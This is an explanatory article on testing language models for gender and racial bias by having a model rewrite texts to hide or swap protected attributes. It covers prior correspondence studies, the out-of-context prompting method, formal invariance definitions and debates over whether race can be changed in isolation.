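# Rewriting texts to hide or add gender, race and other protected attributes as a test of whether language models rely on them

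## What the rewriting test is and where it comes from

A rewriting test checks whether a language model's decision about a person depends on that person's gender, race or another characteristic that should make no difference. The tester has a language model rewrite a text to remove the characteristic or replace it with a different one, then compares the decisions on the different versions.

Suppose a language model is given a short biography and must label its subject "nurse" or "surgeon". The biography says that she graduated with honours in 1998 and has long worked in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. The model outputs "nurse". Weight loss surgery would fit either job, so the tester wants to know whether the word "she" affected the answer. The natural check is to give the model the same biography written about a man, and producing that second version is most of the work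 in a rewriting test.

Here, gender is the *protected attribute*, a characteristic that should not influence the decision under test. An *explicit cue* states the attribute directly ("she", "a Black man"). An *implicit cue* is anything else from which a reader can infer it, such as a first name, a hobby, a college or a dialect. Implicit cues are harder to find and change than explicit ones because they can appear anywhere in a text. For example, a biography that uses "he" throughout but mentions a sorority may still suggest that its subject is a woman, which makes it a poor test of how a model treats men.

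One model, the *rewriter*, alters the text, and another, the *model under test*, makes the decision. The same model can do both jobs if the second call starts in a fresh context, with no record of the rewriting. *Obfuscation* hides the protected attribute, so that a reader cannot tell, for example, whether the biography describes a man or a woman. *Attribute injection* adds a chosen value of the attribute. A tester who obfuscates the biography and then injects "female" into one copy and "male" into another has a *counterfactual pair*, two texts meant to differ only in the protected attribute.

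### Why existing texts do not settle the question

A much easier method is to collect real biographies of men and women and compare how the model treats them. In *Bias in Bios*, the source of the invented biography above, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) did this with 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations. They trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text after the opening sentence. The simplest classifier, based only on which words occurred, correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones.

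That gap matters to the surgeons it disadvantages, but its cause is unclear. Women in the collection may have specialised in other kinds of surgery or described their work differently, so even a classifier that ignored "she" could have produced a gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also removed the first names, swapped the pronouns and titles, and left everything else unchanged. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier, so the explicit cues did have an effect.

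They then deleted the names, pronouns and titles and trained new classifiers to guess gender from what remained. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, these were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Some of that accuracy came from the short list of deleted words, which left in "husband" and "mother", both among the most predictive words. But a longer list may not remove every cue. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) also neutralised kinship terms and words like "fraternity" in 8,992 letters for applicants to a medical residency. Their classifiers still reached up to 68% accuracy, but always guessing "male" would have done as well, because 69% of the letters were for men. The words that their analysis linked to letters for women are more informative. They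 included "emotional" and "humanitarian", which few people would think to put on a list of gendered terms.

De-Arteaga and colleagues separated two questions: what a classifier would predict if a biography had used the other gender's indicators, and what it would predict if the subject had been of the other gender. Swapping the indicators answers only the first. If a female surgeon had lived as a man, she might have trained elsewhere, chosen another specialty and written about it in a different tone. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered the second question arguably more interesting, but held that nobody can answer it without also changing everything else that is correlated with gender. A rewriting test falls between the two, because it changes more than the pronouns and the tester has to decide how much more.

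### The correspondence experiment

Economists had faced the same problem with human employers. Surveys show that Black and white workers with similar recorded skills fare differently, but employers see things about applicants that surveys don't record, so the difference could come from the applicants or from how employers treat them. Some researchers sent matched pairs of trained actors to job interviews. Critics objected that no two people are alike in every respect an employer might notice, and the actors knew what the study was for.

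A *correspondence experiment* uses written applications instead of actors. The researcher controls everything in the applications and varies a single cue. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They randomly gave each résumé either a very white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, or a very African-American-sounding one, such as Lakisha Washington. Applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with African-American names about 15. Because the same résumé went out sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other, differences in qualifications could not explain the gap.

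To signal race, Bertrand and Mullainathan took distinctive names from Massachusetts birth records and then asked 30 people in Chicago about each one. They dropped names that many people did not associate with the intended race, such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively African-American by frequency. They used names rather than membership of a minority organisation because a membership might convey more than race. Names might also convey more than race, and the researchers acknowledged that, strictly, they had measured the effect of how a name sounds. They checked separately whether the names were standing in for social class and found little sign of it.

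The design carries over easily to language models and has an advantage there, because the tester can show the same model both versions of a résumé. An employer would notice the same résumé under two names, but a model called in a fresh context has no memory of the earlier call. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in name, and found that the direction of the racial gap varied with the model's generation. They criticise an earlier study of language models for using résumés scraped from real candidates, whose differences in education, experience and skills could also explain differences in the results.

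Changing a name works for a résumé laid out in fixed fields but does much less for a reference letter or a doctor's note, where gender may appear throughout the text. It is also unclear how far results obtained with names hold for other cues. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, covering 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the models' responses. Both the size and the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue.

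### From word lists to prompted models

The first way of altering whole sentences was to swap words from a list. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested systems that work out which words in a text refer to the same person. They took sentences such as "The doctor ran because he is late", replaced "he" with "she", and recorded how the score for linking the pronoun to "doctor" changed. They measured bias as the average difference in score across such pairs. They described this as a loose form of causal testing, because if the two sentences differ only in gender, the difference in score is the effect of gender.

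Their test sentences came from templates, where swapping words rarely causes errors, but in ordinary prose it often does. "Her" has to become "him" in one place and "his" in another. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) also used grammatical tagging to solve this problem, although it drew its dictionary from edits by crowd workers. As *It's All in the Name* (2019) explains, swapping 124 word pairs mechanically would also make Elizabeth a king, so Lu and colleagues added a rule that leaves gendered words alone when they refer to someone with a proper name. The rule is reasonable for preparing training data, which was its purpose, but it would ruin a test on biographies, whose subjects are nearly always named. Rules of grammar also can't prevent a swap from producing a man who has hot flashes because of menopause, an example cited in *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024).

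Word lists also miss implicit cues, which two systems from 2021 tried to address by training models to neutralise text. *Detect and Perturb* (He, Majumder and McAuley, 2021) presented DEPEN, which first finds and masks the words that most help a classifier guess the attribute. A second model then fills the gaps, steered during generation towards wording for which the classifier would give every group the same probability. In one reference letter, rule-based replacement had changed "lovely girl" to "lovely person", while DEPEN also treated "lovely" as a cue and wrote "young student". Across the letters, a gender classifier's accuracy was about 92% on the original sentences, 74% after rule-based replacement and 52% after DEPEN.

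*Style Pooling* (Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) deals with an author's writing style, which can reveal age or race even when the text is about something else. The system learns from texts sorted by group and rewrites each one into a shared style. One variant keeps the features that the groups have in common, and the other mixes in features from all of them. On blogs by teenagers and adults, the first variant only reduced a classifier's accuracy at guessing the author's age from 64.7% to 64.2%. Stronger settings reduced it to 59.8% but made the text noticeably less fluent. Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick suspected that the classifier was relying on the blogs' topics, which a change of style does not alter.

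Both systems need a large collection of texts labelled with the attribute (DEPEN's classifiers learned from 22,201 letters), and each new attribute requires new labels and new training. Both can hide an attribute but can't add one, so a tester can use them to see whether an answer changes when gender is hidden, but not to produce a man's and a woman's version of the same biography.

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, used 98,583 rewrites by human annotators to train a rewriter that adds a chosen attribute to a text. Its input is a passage, a word in the passage that refers to a demographic group, and a target attribute. Given a passage on Queen Victoria and the target "man", it produced a consistent account of King Victor, his mother and his reluctance to marry. It handles gender, race and age, and extending it to other attributes would require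 more human rewrites. Qian and colleagues deliberately kept words such as "surgeon" and "pink", which are only statistically associated with a gender, because they wanted to break those associations in training data. When the rewriter is used to test a model, this choice leaves many implicit cues to the original attribute in the text.

Prompted language models removed the need to train a rewriter. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, gave Google's LaMDA model online comments with plain instructions such as "make this not about Muslims", and used the rewritten comments to test a toxic-comment classifier. They needed little more than a new instruction to cover a new attribute, although they did train a small classifier to help filter the output. LaMDA could make changes that no word list would contain. In a comment about a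 Jewish gun owners' group, it replaced both the group's full name and its abbreviation with the National Rifle Association. In another, it turned headscarves into yarmulkes, but it also turned a Muslim woman into a Jewish man, although nobody had asked it to change the gender.

In early results, prompting did not consistently outperform word substitution. On 200 comments that mentioned Islam, human raters accepted 84.5% of the rewrites made by word substitution and 62.3% of the language model's. In a small sample on other topics, the two methods performed about equally well. The model's main fault was leaving traces of the attribute. Only 43.9% of its rewrites of comments about transgender people removed every reference to the subject. Fryer and colleagues attributed part of this to their automatic ranking, because the model had often produced an acceptable version that the ranking placed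 lower. LaMDA is now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

### A remedy that can serve as a test

*Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2024) proposed *out-of-context (OOC) prompting*, the best-specified version of the prompted approach. Cotta and Maddison designed it as a remedy, to make a trained model's predictions fairer at "test time", when the model is in use, without retraining it, which only a few companies can afford to do. The final version of the paper appeared in a machine learning journal in 2025.

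In this procedure, a language model first rewrites the text to hide the attribute, then rewrites it again to add one drawn at random, and then makes its prediction from the result. When resources allow, the model repeats this several times and takes the majority answer. Earlier work had asked a model in a single step what a text would have been like with a different attribute. Cotta and Maddison split the task into two steps because a model may recognise the attribute from one part of a text and still overlook subtle references to it in another. During both steps, the model receives secret information about the text, which it may use but not disclose. The aim is a statistical form of fairness that Cotta and Maddison call stratified invariance.

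The tester can turn the remedy into a test by comparing the model's answers instead of taking the majority. The tester makes both a male and a female version from the same obfuscated biography, rather than choosing the gender at random, gives both to the model, and records how often the answers differ and in which direction. Qian and colleagues had already used their own rewriter in a similar way to calculate a "fairscore", the percentage of a classifier's predictions that change when the rewriter alters the demographic references in the input.

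Errors in the rewrites matter more in the test than in the remedy, where a clumsy sentence in one of three versions may well not affect the outcome of the vote. The test counts each version separately, so any other change the rewriter makes can be mistaken for an effect of the attribute. Qian and colleagues give an example in which their rewriter changed a "black Austin Powers" to an Asian one but left the article as "A" instead of "An". If the model under test is sensitive to grammatical errors, and one group's versions contain more of them, the resulting difference will show up in the fairscore as bias.

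## Deciding what should change and what must stay fixed

A tester has to decide what a rewrite should change before identifying errors in it. Changing "she" to "he" is clearly intended, and leaving "a" before "Asian" is clearly a mistake, but many cases are less clear. For example, whether the male version of a female surgeon's biography should still mention patient support depends on what the tester wants to learn about the model.

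### Three kinds of invariance

Cotta and Maddison distinguish three properties that a fair model might have. In their notation, Z is the protected attribute, X is the text and Ŷ is the model's answer. Ŷ(z) is the answer the model would give if the attribute had been z and the text had differed accordingly. For a female surgeon, Ŷ(female) is the answer to her actual biography, and Ŷ(male) is the answer to the biography she would have had as a man. With existing texts, we can observe only one of these answers for each person.

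*Counterfactual invariance* is the strictest property:

Ŷ(z) = Ŷ(z′) for all values z and z′, with probability 1.

Each individual gets the same answer whatever the attribute is set to.

*Intervention invariance* concerns only the overall distribution of answers:

P(Ŷ(z) = y) = P(Ŷ(z′) = y) for all z and z′ and every answer y.

Labelling the same share of men and women "surgeon" when genders are assigned to the biographies at random is a much weaker requirement than giving each person the same answer regardless of gender. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows this with an example that can be adapted to biographies. Suppose half of all people have some hidden trait, and a model answers "surgeon" for men who have it and women who lack it. Half of the men and half of the women are then labelled "surgeon", yet changing anyone's gender would change the answer. The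 maximum share of people whose answer could depend on gender is smaller when the model gives one answer much more often than the other. By the paper's formula, if the model labels 10% of each gender "surgeon", at most 20% of people could get a different answer as a man than as a woman.

*Stratified invariance* requires the distributions to match within groups:

P(Ŷ(z) = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ(z′) = y | S = s) for all z and z′, every y and every s.

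S is a measured property of the case, such as the person's true occupation. Among surgeons, the model must answer "surgeon" equally often whether the biographies are set to male or female, and the same must hold among nurses.

The other two properties are the limiting cases of this one. If S is a constant, everyone belongs to a single group and the condition reduces to intervention invariance. If S records how the model would answer for each person under every value of the attribute, the condition becomes counterfactual invariance. One group then consists of everyone whom the model would call a nurse as a woman and a surgeon as a man. The probability of "surgeon" in that group is 0 for the female versions and 1 for the male versions, so the condition holds only if the group is empty. The same is true of any other group whose members' answers depend on gender. Nobody can measure this S in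 existing data, but an S that contains all the background facts on which the answer depends has the same effect. In Fawkes and Evans's example, setting S to the hidden trait alone is enough, because among people with the trait, the model calls every man a surgeon and no woman a surgeon.

Cotta and Maddison checked whether a more detailed S brings a real model closer to treating individuals alike. Language models are known to let a person's stated preference affect unrelated answers. A model told that a man likes koalas, for example, may suggest that his favourite food is eucalyptus salad. Each test paragraph combined such a preference with three background facts about the person, each with two possible values. This let Cotta and Maddison generate every version of every case and count how often the preference changed the answer. They then ran OOC prompting on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model,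 with one, two or all three facts in S. The answers generally depended less on the preference as S grew, although the improvement wasn't steady in one of the three tasks. Even with all three facts in S, the model didn't treat every individual alike. Cotta and Maddison think this was probably because the rewrites were imperfect.

Comparing a model's answers to two versions of the same person's biography tests counterfactual invariance directly, but it requires very reliable rewriting. If a few rewrites are garbled at random, some answers will flip in each direction, and each flip will look like a failure of counterfactual invariance. Most of these flips will cancel out in the rates for a whole group.

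### Choosing S from the way the texts arose

A tester with only existing texts has to compare different people, which works if S makes the men and women in each group comparable. S is an *adjustment set* if it meets two conditions:

the potential answers Ŷ(z) are independent of Z, given S; and 0 < P(Z = z | S = s) < 1.

The first condition means that, among people with the same S, knowing a person's gender gives no information about how the model would answer the male or female version of their text. The second means that every group with the same S contains both men and women.

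Cotta and Maddison's Lemma 1 then gives a complete test. If S is an adjustment set, the model satisfies stratified invariance exactly when Ŷ is independent of Z given S. The proof is short. Under the two conditions,

P(Ŷ(z) = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ = y | Z = z, S = s).

The left side is the rate at which the model would output y if everyone in the group had attribute z. The right side is the rate among group members who actually have z, which can be computed from observed data. If one side is the same for every z, so is the other. SI-bias, the largest gap between these observed rates, is therefore zero exactly when stratified invariance holds.

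Two definitions of fairness follow from the lemma. If S is empty, Ŷ must be independent of Z. This is *demographic parity*, which means the model gives each answer equally often for men and women. If S is the correct answer Y, Ŷ must be independent of Z given Y. This is *equalised odds*, which means the model gives each answer equally often for male and female surgeons, and equally often for male and female nurses. The two definitions can conflict. If 80% of the men in a collection and 20% of the women are surgeons, a model that is always right satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity, because it answers "surgeon" for 80% of the men and 20% of the women, a gap of 60 percentage points.

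Which definition applies depends on how the texts came about. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) worked this out in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* using causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Cotta and Maddison use three such graphs. In each, they choose S to block any link between the attribute and the text or label that the attribute doesn't cause.

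In the graph for biographies, a person's occupation and gender both influence the text. Gender and occupation are also associated for an unspecified reason, so most of the women's biographies may be about nurses. Simply comparing men and women would then partly compare surgeons and nurses. Holding the occupation fixed removes this link, so S is the occupation.

In the product reviews, Z is the reviewer's sentiment, positive or negative, which isn't a protected attribute. The model predicts whether other shoppers found the review helpful. Shoppers vote on helpfulness in response to the text, so the text affects the votes. The votes and the sentiment may also have a hidden common cause. Veitch and colleagues suggest, for example, that books may get more positive reviews than other products, and that people who buy books may be quicker to click "helpful". The votes are then a *collider*, a variable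 with more than one arrow pointing into it, here from the text and from the hidden cause. A collider blocks the link that runs through it unless it is held fixed. S is therefore empty, because there is nothing to adjust for, and adding the votes to S would open the kind of link that S is meant to block.

For online comments, the label is whether a comment is toxic, and again the text comes before the label. But here Cotta and Maddison assume that toxic comments about minorities were especially likely to be collected. Inclusion in the collection is therefore a collider, and studying only the collected comments holds it fixed, which opens a link between the group mentioned and toxicity. Holding the toxicity label fixed closes that link, so S is the label.

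S differs between the reviews and the comments only because of an assumption about a process that nobody observed. Cotta and Maddison acknowledge that data alone can't show whether S is a valid adjustment set. The graph for biographies is also questionable because it has no arrow from gender to occupation. If social expectations steer women towards nursing, occupation is partly an effect of gender, and holding it fixed hides part of gender's effect. A tester may still want to hold occupation fixed because a model should classify a surgeon as a surgeon, but this is a judgement about fairness that doesn't follow from Lemma 1.

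Part of the gap between male and female surgeons in *Bias in Bios* may come from differences in specialty. In the same graph, gender may influence anything in the text, including specialty, so the whole gap counts as a failure of stratified invariance. A rewriting test that changes only names and pronouns would miss any part of the gap that comes from specialty. That is the right result if the tester thinks a model may fairly take specialty into account, but the test and the comparison of existing texts will then give different figures for the same model.

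### What rewriting can guarantee

Developers have long trained models on texts in which the attribute has been changed at random. With enough examples, the training data pairs every kind of person with every value of the attribute, and the model learns to ignore the attribute. A similar method can be tried on a finished model by rewriting a biography many times, sometimes as a man's and sometimes as a woman's, and averaging the answers. Cotta and Maddison explain that this doesn't make the model treat each individual alike, because the facts behind a text still vary from person to person and averaging doesn't remove their influence.

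Even with an ideal rewriter, the model's answers about a person can depend on the gender in the original biography. Suppose that half the surgeons in a group play rugby, that biographies mention rugby only when the subject is a man, and that the model answers "surgeon" only for men who play. The rewriter returns male and female versions equally often. Given the male biography of a player, it keeps the rugby in every male version, so the model answers "surgeon" 50% of the time. If the same person had been a woman, her biography wouldn't mention rugby, and the rewriter would have to guess whether she plays. It would include rugby in half of the male versions, so the model would answer "surgeon" 25% of the time. For a surgeon who doesn't play, the figures are 0% starting from the male biography and 25% starting from the female one. Averaged over the whole group, both starting points give 25%.

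Theorem 1 guarantees this equality over the group. In the procedure it covers, the rewriter works out the original attribute z from the text and S, draws a new value z⁺ at random, and produces a version of the text with that value, which goes to the model. The resulting predictions satisfy stratified invariance, however biased the model is, under two assumptions:

- The text and S together fully determine the attribute, so the rewriter can recover it.
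- The rewriter can sample from the true distribution of X(z⁺) given X(z) and S. In other words, it can write the text that might really have existed if the attribute had been different.

The proof averages the rewrites over all the original texts in a group. This gives the distribution of texts the group would have had with the new attribute, and that distribution no longer depends on the original attribute.

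The theorem applies to a single rewrite of each text. The majority vote that Cotta and Maddison add to reduce random variation can upset the balance. In the rugby example, a majority vote over three rewrites gives "surgeon" for 25% of the group when starting from the male biographies and about 16% when starting from the female ones. Comparing the versions instead of voting avoids this problem.

Recovering the attribute is a fair assumption for biographies, which are full of names and pronouns. Cotta and Maddison call the other assumption their strongest. To write true counterfactual texts, a language model would in effect have to have seen them during training, such as the same person's biography as a man and as a woman. Training data consists mostly of observations, in which each person appears only one way, and counterfactuals are rare outside carefully controlled settings. A rewriter may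 have learned how male and female surgeons' biographies differ on average without learning how any one biography would change if the surgeon's gender were different. If it therefore adds rugby to every man's biography, the test will measure the tested model's response to rugby players.

Fawkes and Evans proved that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is counterfactually invariant only if it uses nothing that the attribute affects. If gender affects everything in a biography, the only invariant predictors are those that give everyone the same answer. So even with a perfect rewriter, hardly any useful model could pass a test that changes everything gender might have changed and requires the same answer for each individual before and after the rewrite. The tester therefore has to hold some features of the text fixed, and must choose them on grounds other than the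 theorem.

### Whether race can be changed on its own

The formulas assume that an attribute can change while everything else about the person stays the same. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that this makes no sense for race. Kohler-Hausmann holds, as many scholars do, that race is a social construction, a system of meanings and practices built up over centuries, rather than a bodily trait. In the United States, race influences the medical care a person receives before birth, where they live and their schooling. Asking what would happen to the same person if only their race changed is then like asking how a country would fare if it were Uruguay instead of Germany but otherwise identical.

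The difficulty remains with written applications, because the same credential can mean different things for applicants of different races. Suppose a researcher lists a high school diploma for both a Black and a white applicant. Given the long history of segregation and neglect of Black schools, an employer may assume that the Black applicant's school was worse. Naming the same mostly white school for both might prompt other assumptions, and the city may have few integrated schools to name instead. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present the credential.

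Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raised the same objection to causal graphs. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual graph has one arrow from sex to admission and another path that runs through the choice of department. To separate the two, an analyst must be able to change one without changing the other, a requirement called *modularity*. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many supposed effects of sex are part of what being a man or a woman means in a society, so removing them all leaves only a physical feature with no more social meaning than shoe size.

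One response, proposed by Greiner and Rubin (2011) in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, is to study how a decision-maker's perception of race affects the decision, instead of trying to change the person. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treated race as a collection of elements, some of which a researcher can vary separately, such as by showing people a single racial cue. In a passage that Kohler-Hausmann quotes, Sen and Wasow prefer to call the cue a signal, because researchers control what people see but not what they perceive. The most useful elements are closely tied to race and easy to change. Lecture slides by Wasow and Sen (2025), in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, give surnames as an example: about 90% of Americans called Washington are Black, as are about 75% of those called Jefferson. The slides describe the approach as only a "partial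 solution" to the problem that race can't be manipulated.

Treating race as a bundle of separable elements suits a rewriting test, since the rewriter changes cues in a text rather than a person. But Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the elements can be separated so neatly, because each may owe its meaning to the rest of the bundle. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, make a similar case about perception. They cite psychological research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when a Black person did the pushing. A study that varies race and holds "the same behaviour" fixed may therefore show observers what they take to be two different behaviours. Names cause similar trouble, since Black-sounding names also prompt beliefs about income and criminal records. Bertrand and Mullainathan treated social class as a rival explanation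 and checked whether their names were standing in for it, but for Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, a belief about class may be part of perceiving someone as Black.

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) try to keep race as a cause while accepting that it is socially constructed. They compare race to a colour. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one because it is red, and nobody can change the object from red to blue without also changing its shade. Similarly, race is a high-level description of many attributes, such as appearance, ancestry and social position, and changing it always means changing some of them. On this view, swapping the name on a résumé measures the effect of race only if a change of race would have the same effect on the outcome whichever underlying attributes changed. Testers can check this by comparing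 different cues to the same race, which should have roughly the same effect. Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for one group in medical prompts had only partly overlapping effects, which suggests that language models often fail this condition.

Neither side rejects the experiments. Kohler-Hausmann's title refers to a television sketch in which Eddie Murphy, made up as a white man, is given a newspaper that he has to pay for as himself. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that this is discrimination and that studies built on the same plan can be valuable evidence of it, but argues that they count as evidence because of a shared moral judgement that the two customers ought to be treated alike, given what being Black or white means in that society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann likewise say that empirical tests are possible as long as researchers state and defend their assumptions about what race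 is and what fair treatment requires. Sen and Wasow's approach supports claims about the effect of a particular cue, which are narrower than claims about the effect of race as a whole. If a model scores the same résumé lower under the name Lakisha than under Emily, both sides can accept that the name made the difference, but they disagree about whether to call this the effect of race.

The dispute has practical consequences once a rewriter has to change more than a name. Suppose a résumé lists a degree from Howard University, a historically Black university, and the tester wants a white version. If the rewriter keeps Howard, the text still suggests a Black applicant, or describes a white applicant with an unusual background. Substituting another university changes the applicant's education, which an employer might reasonably care about. The tester has to decide whether graduates of the two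 universities should get the same answer, and write the instructions accordingly.

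## How the rewriter is instructed, and what the secret information does

The instructions must specify what the rewriter should change and what it should keep, for example, whether to treat the Howard degree as a reference to race or as a fact to keep. An OOC prompt has one slot that describes the protected attribute and another, headed "secret information", that describes the property S that every version of the text must share.

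### The procedure step by step

Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Out-Of-Context Prompting Boosts Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Model Predictions*, an early version of their paper, already set out the procedure in nearly its final form. For a biography that the model must label "nurse" or "surgeon", it runs as follows:

1. If S is unknown, ask the model to guess it from the original biography.
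2. Pick one of three wordings of the removal instruction at random.
3. Have the model rewrite the biography under that instruction, with S as secret information, so that the gender no longer shows.
4. Draw "male" or "female" at random, with equal probability.
5. Pick one of three wordings of the adding instruction at random.
6. Have the model rewrite the obfuscated text so that it conveys the drawn gender, again with S as secret information.
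7. Ask the model for the occupation, with the same question it would have received about the original biography.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 until there are m answers, and return the most frequent one.

The rewriting steps use a temperature of 0.7 for OpenAI's GPT models and 0.8 for the others. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The final question uses a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most likely word. The rewrites need some randomness because a vote among three identical texts would be pointless, and random word choice adds more variety. Cotta and Maddison set m to 3 in most of their experiments, but to 1 for gpt-4-turbo, which was expensive, and for clinical notes, which are long.

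A tester needs a female and a male version of each obfuscated text, and should word the instruction for adding gender the same way for both. Otherwise, an effect of the wording could be mistaken for an effect of gender. Repeating the whole procedure is still useful, because it produces several pairs from each biography and shows how much the answers vary between rewrites that convey the same gender.

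Splitting the replacement into removal and addition helps the rewriter catch subtle references to the old gender, and it also has a theoretical basis. The early version of the paper takes this basis from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of counterfactuals. To work out what a text would have been like with a different attribute, one first infers the background facts behind the text, then changes the attribute, and then determines what text would result. The obfuscated biography stands in for the background facts. It is a rough substitute, because a woman's biography with the gender hidden still contains only what someone chose to write about a woman. Cotta and Maddison include the quality of this approximation among the things users should doubt.

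Another reason to separate hiding information from adding it is that both are ordinary writing tasks, which probably appear in a model's training data. The separation also helps with testing, though this benefit matters less for the remedy. If the removal step drops a detail, neither the male nor the female version will contain it, so the loss doesn't create a difference between them.

### What the two prompts ask for

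The removal prompt casts the model as an "expert in text obfuscation working for a security company", hired to rewrite texts with protected content. It adds that the model "cannot cause any harm in this task" because it is only removing or hiding information. This assurance is presumably there to prevent refusals. The adding prompt casts the model as a writing assistant whose client either forgot to mention something or left it implicit. Nothing in this prompt suggests that anyone's gender is being changed, since the model receives only a text without a gender and a request to supply one.

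Both prompts require that readers can still follow everything else in the original, and both end with "Be concise." These demands can conflict, because a rewriter that shortens a biography may cut a detail that the model under test would have used. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, told their rewriter to change nothing except the attribute and to leave even awkward phrasing alone. This stricter rule is better for a test, because an understandable text can still differ from the original in many ways that affect the model's answer.

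The alternative wordings are not quite equivalent. One removal instruction is to hide explicit and implicit mentions of the attribute, another is to ignore any mention of it, and the third is to make sure that the reader can't infer it. Only the third clearly covers a hobby or college that suggests gender without mentioning it. Among the adding instructions, one is to add or transform implicit mentions, another is to set all direct and indirect references to the new value, and the third is just to add "male" or "female", which a single pronoun would satisfy. Mixing strong and weak instructions does little harm when the answers are combined by a vote, but a tester should record which wording produced each rewrite, or use only the strongest one.

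Cotta and Maddison filled the slots differently for each of their five collections of texts:

| Texts | Values to draw from | What the rewriter hides and then sets | Secret information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | male, female | every direct or indirect reference to the person's gender, such as a name | the passage is from the biography of a nurse, or of a surgeon |
| Online comments | male, female; or black, white, unknown; or Muslim, Christian | the gender of the people mentioned, any racial information, or any mention of a religion | the comment is toxic, or non-toxic |
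| Product reviews | positive, negative | the sentiment of the review | the text is a product review |
| Yes/no questions about a person, such as whether to raise their credit limit | male, female; or black, white; or an age of 20–30 or 60–100 | the person's gender, race or age | the text is a hypothetical decision question |
| Clinical notes | employed, unemployed, unknown or undisclosed, removed | the patient's social history and any mention of work | whether the patient has a history of alcohol abuse |

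For the reviews and the decision questions, S is empty, so the secret information only names the type of text. For the other three, the secret information contains the correct answer. Two of the lists also include values such as "unknown", which leave the attribute out. A tester could compare such a version with the other two to see whether the model treats one group worse than a person of unstated race, or the other group better.

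For the clinical notes, the description of the attribute is too broad, which creates a conflict for the rewriter. The attribute is employment, but the rewriter has to hide the patient's whole social history, which is also where doctors record how much a patient drinks. A rewriter that follows this instruction closely will delete the main evidence of alcohol abuse, but the secret information requires the note to still describe a patient who abuses alcohol. Limiting the description to work would have avoided this conflict.

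### One biography in four versions

The table below gives a constructed example. The subject is a nurse, and the rewriter receives this as secret information in both steps.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Maria graduated with honours in 1998 and has spent over twenty years in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. She sings in a women's choir and lives in Leeds with her husband. |
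| Obfuscated | M. graduated with honours in 1998 and has spent over twenty years in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. They sing in a choir and live in Leeds with their spouse. |
| Female | Margaret graduated with honours in 1998 and has spent over twenty years in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. She sings in a women's choir and lives in Leeds with her husband. |
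| Male | Martin graduated with honours in 1998 and has spent over twenty years in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. He sings in a men's choir and lives in Leeds with his wife. |

The tester compares the answers for Margaret and Martin, rather than Maria and Martin, because Martin's biography has been rewritten twice and Maria's has not been rewritten. The details about the choir and the marriage had to change along with the name. If Martin still sang in a women's choir, the text would confuse readers, and if he lived with his husband, it would suggest a different sexual orientation as well as a different gender.

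The description of the work is the same in all four versions, and none contains the word "nurse", which is what the secret information is meant to achieve. In a poor rewrite, the male version could be that Martin "has spent over twenty years performing weight loss surgery". That sentence describes a surgeon, so the model under test would be right to change its answer.

### Keeping a fact true without stating it

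Theorem 1 requires the rewriter to draw from the texts that might have existed given the original text and S. The rewriter receives S through the secret information, which specifies, for example, that the man in a biography is a nurse, when the model's general knowledge of how people write about men might lead it to choose another occupation. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) discusses a cruder method, which alters the internal activations of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, to make biographies of men more like biographies of women. Earlier researchers had found that this could also change the person's profession, because the model and its training data associate professions with genders. A prompted rewriter has learned similar associations.

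The prompt says that it is "very very important" for the rewritten text to keep the secret property, "otherwise we can get fired". It also tells the rewriter to use the secret information without stating it explicitly. Cotta and Maddison explain the need for secrecy when S is the answer itself. If the rewritten biography says that Martin is a nurse, the model under test will repeat the secret information instead of working out the answer.

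For a test, this means that disclosure hides bias. Matton and colleagues derived a formula that shows why. It uses log-odds, where a probability p becomes log(p / (1 − p)), so that 50% becomes 0 and higher probabilities become positive numbers. With nurses and surgeons in place of their attorneys and paralegals, the model's log-odds for "nurse" on a version with gender z are

log-odds(nurse) = a + λ(z).

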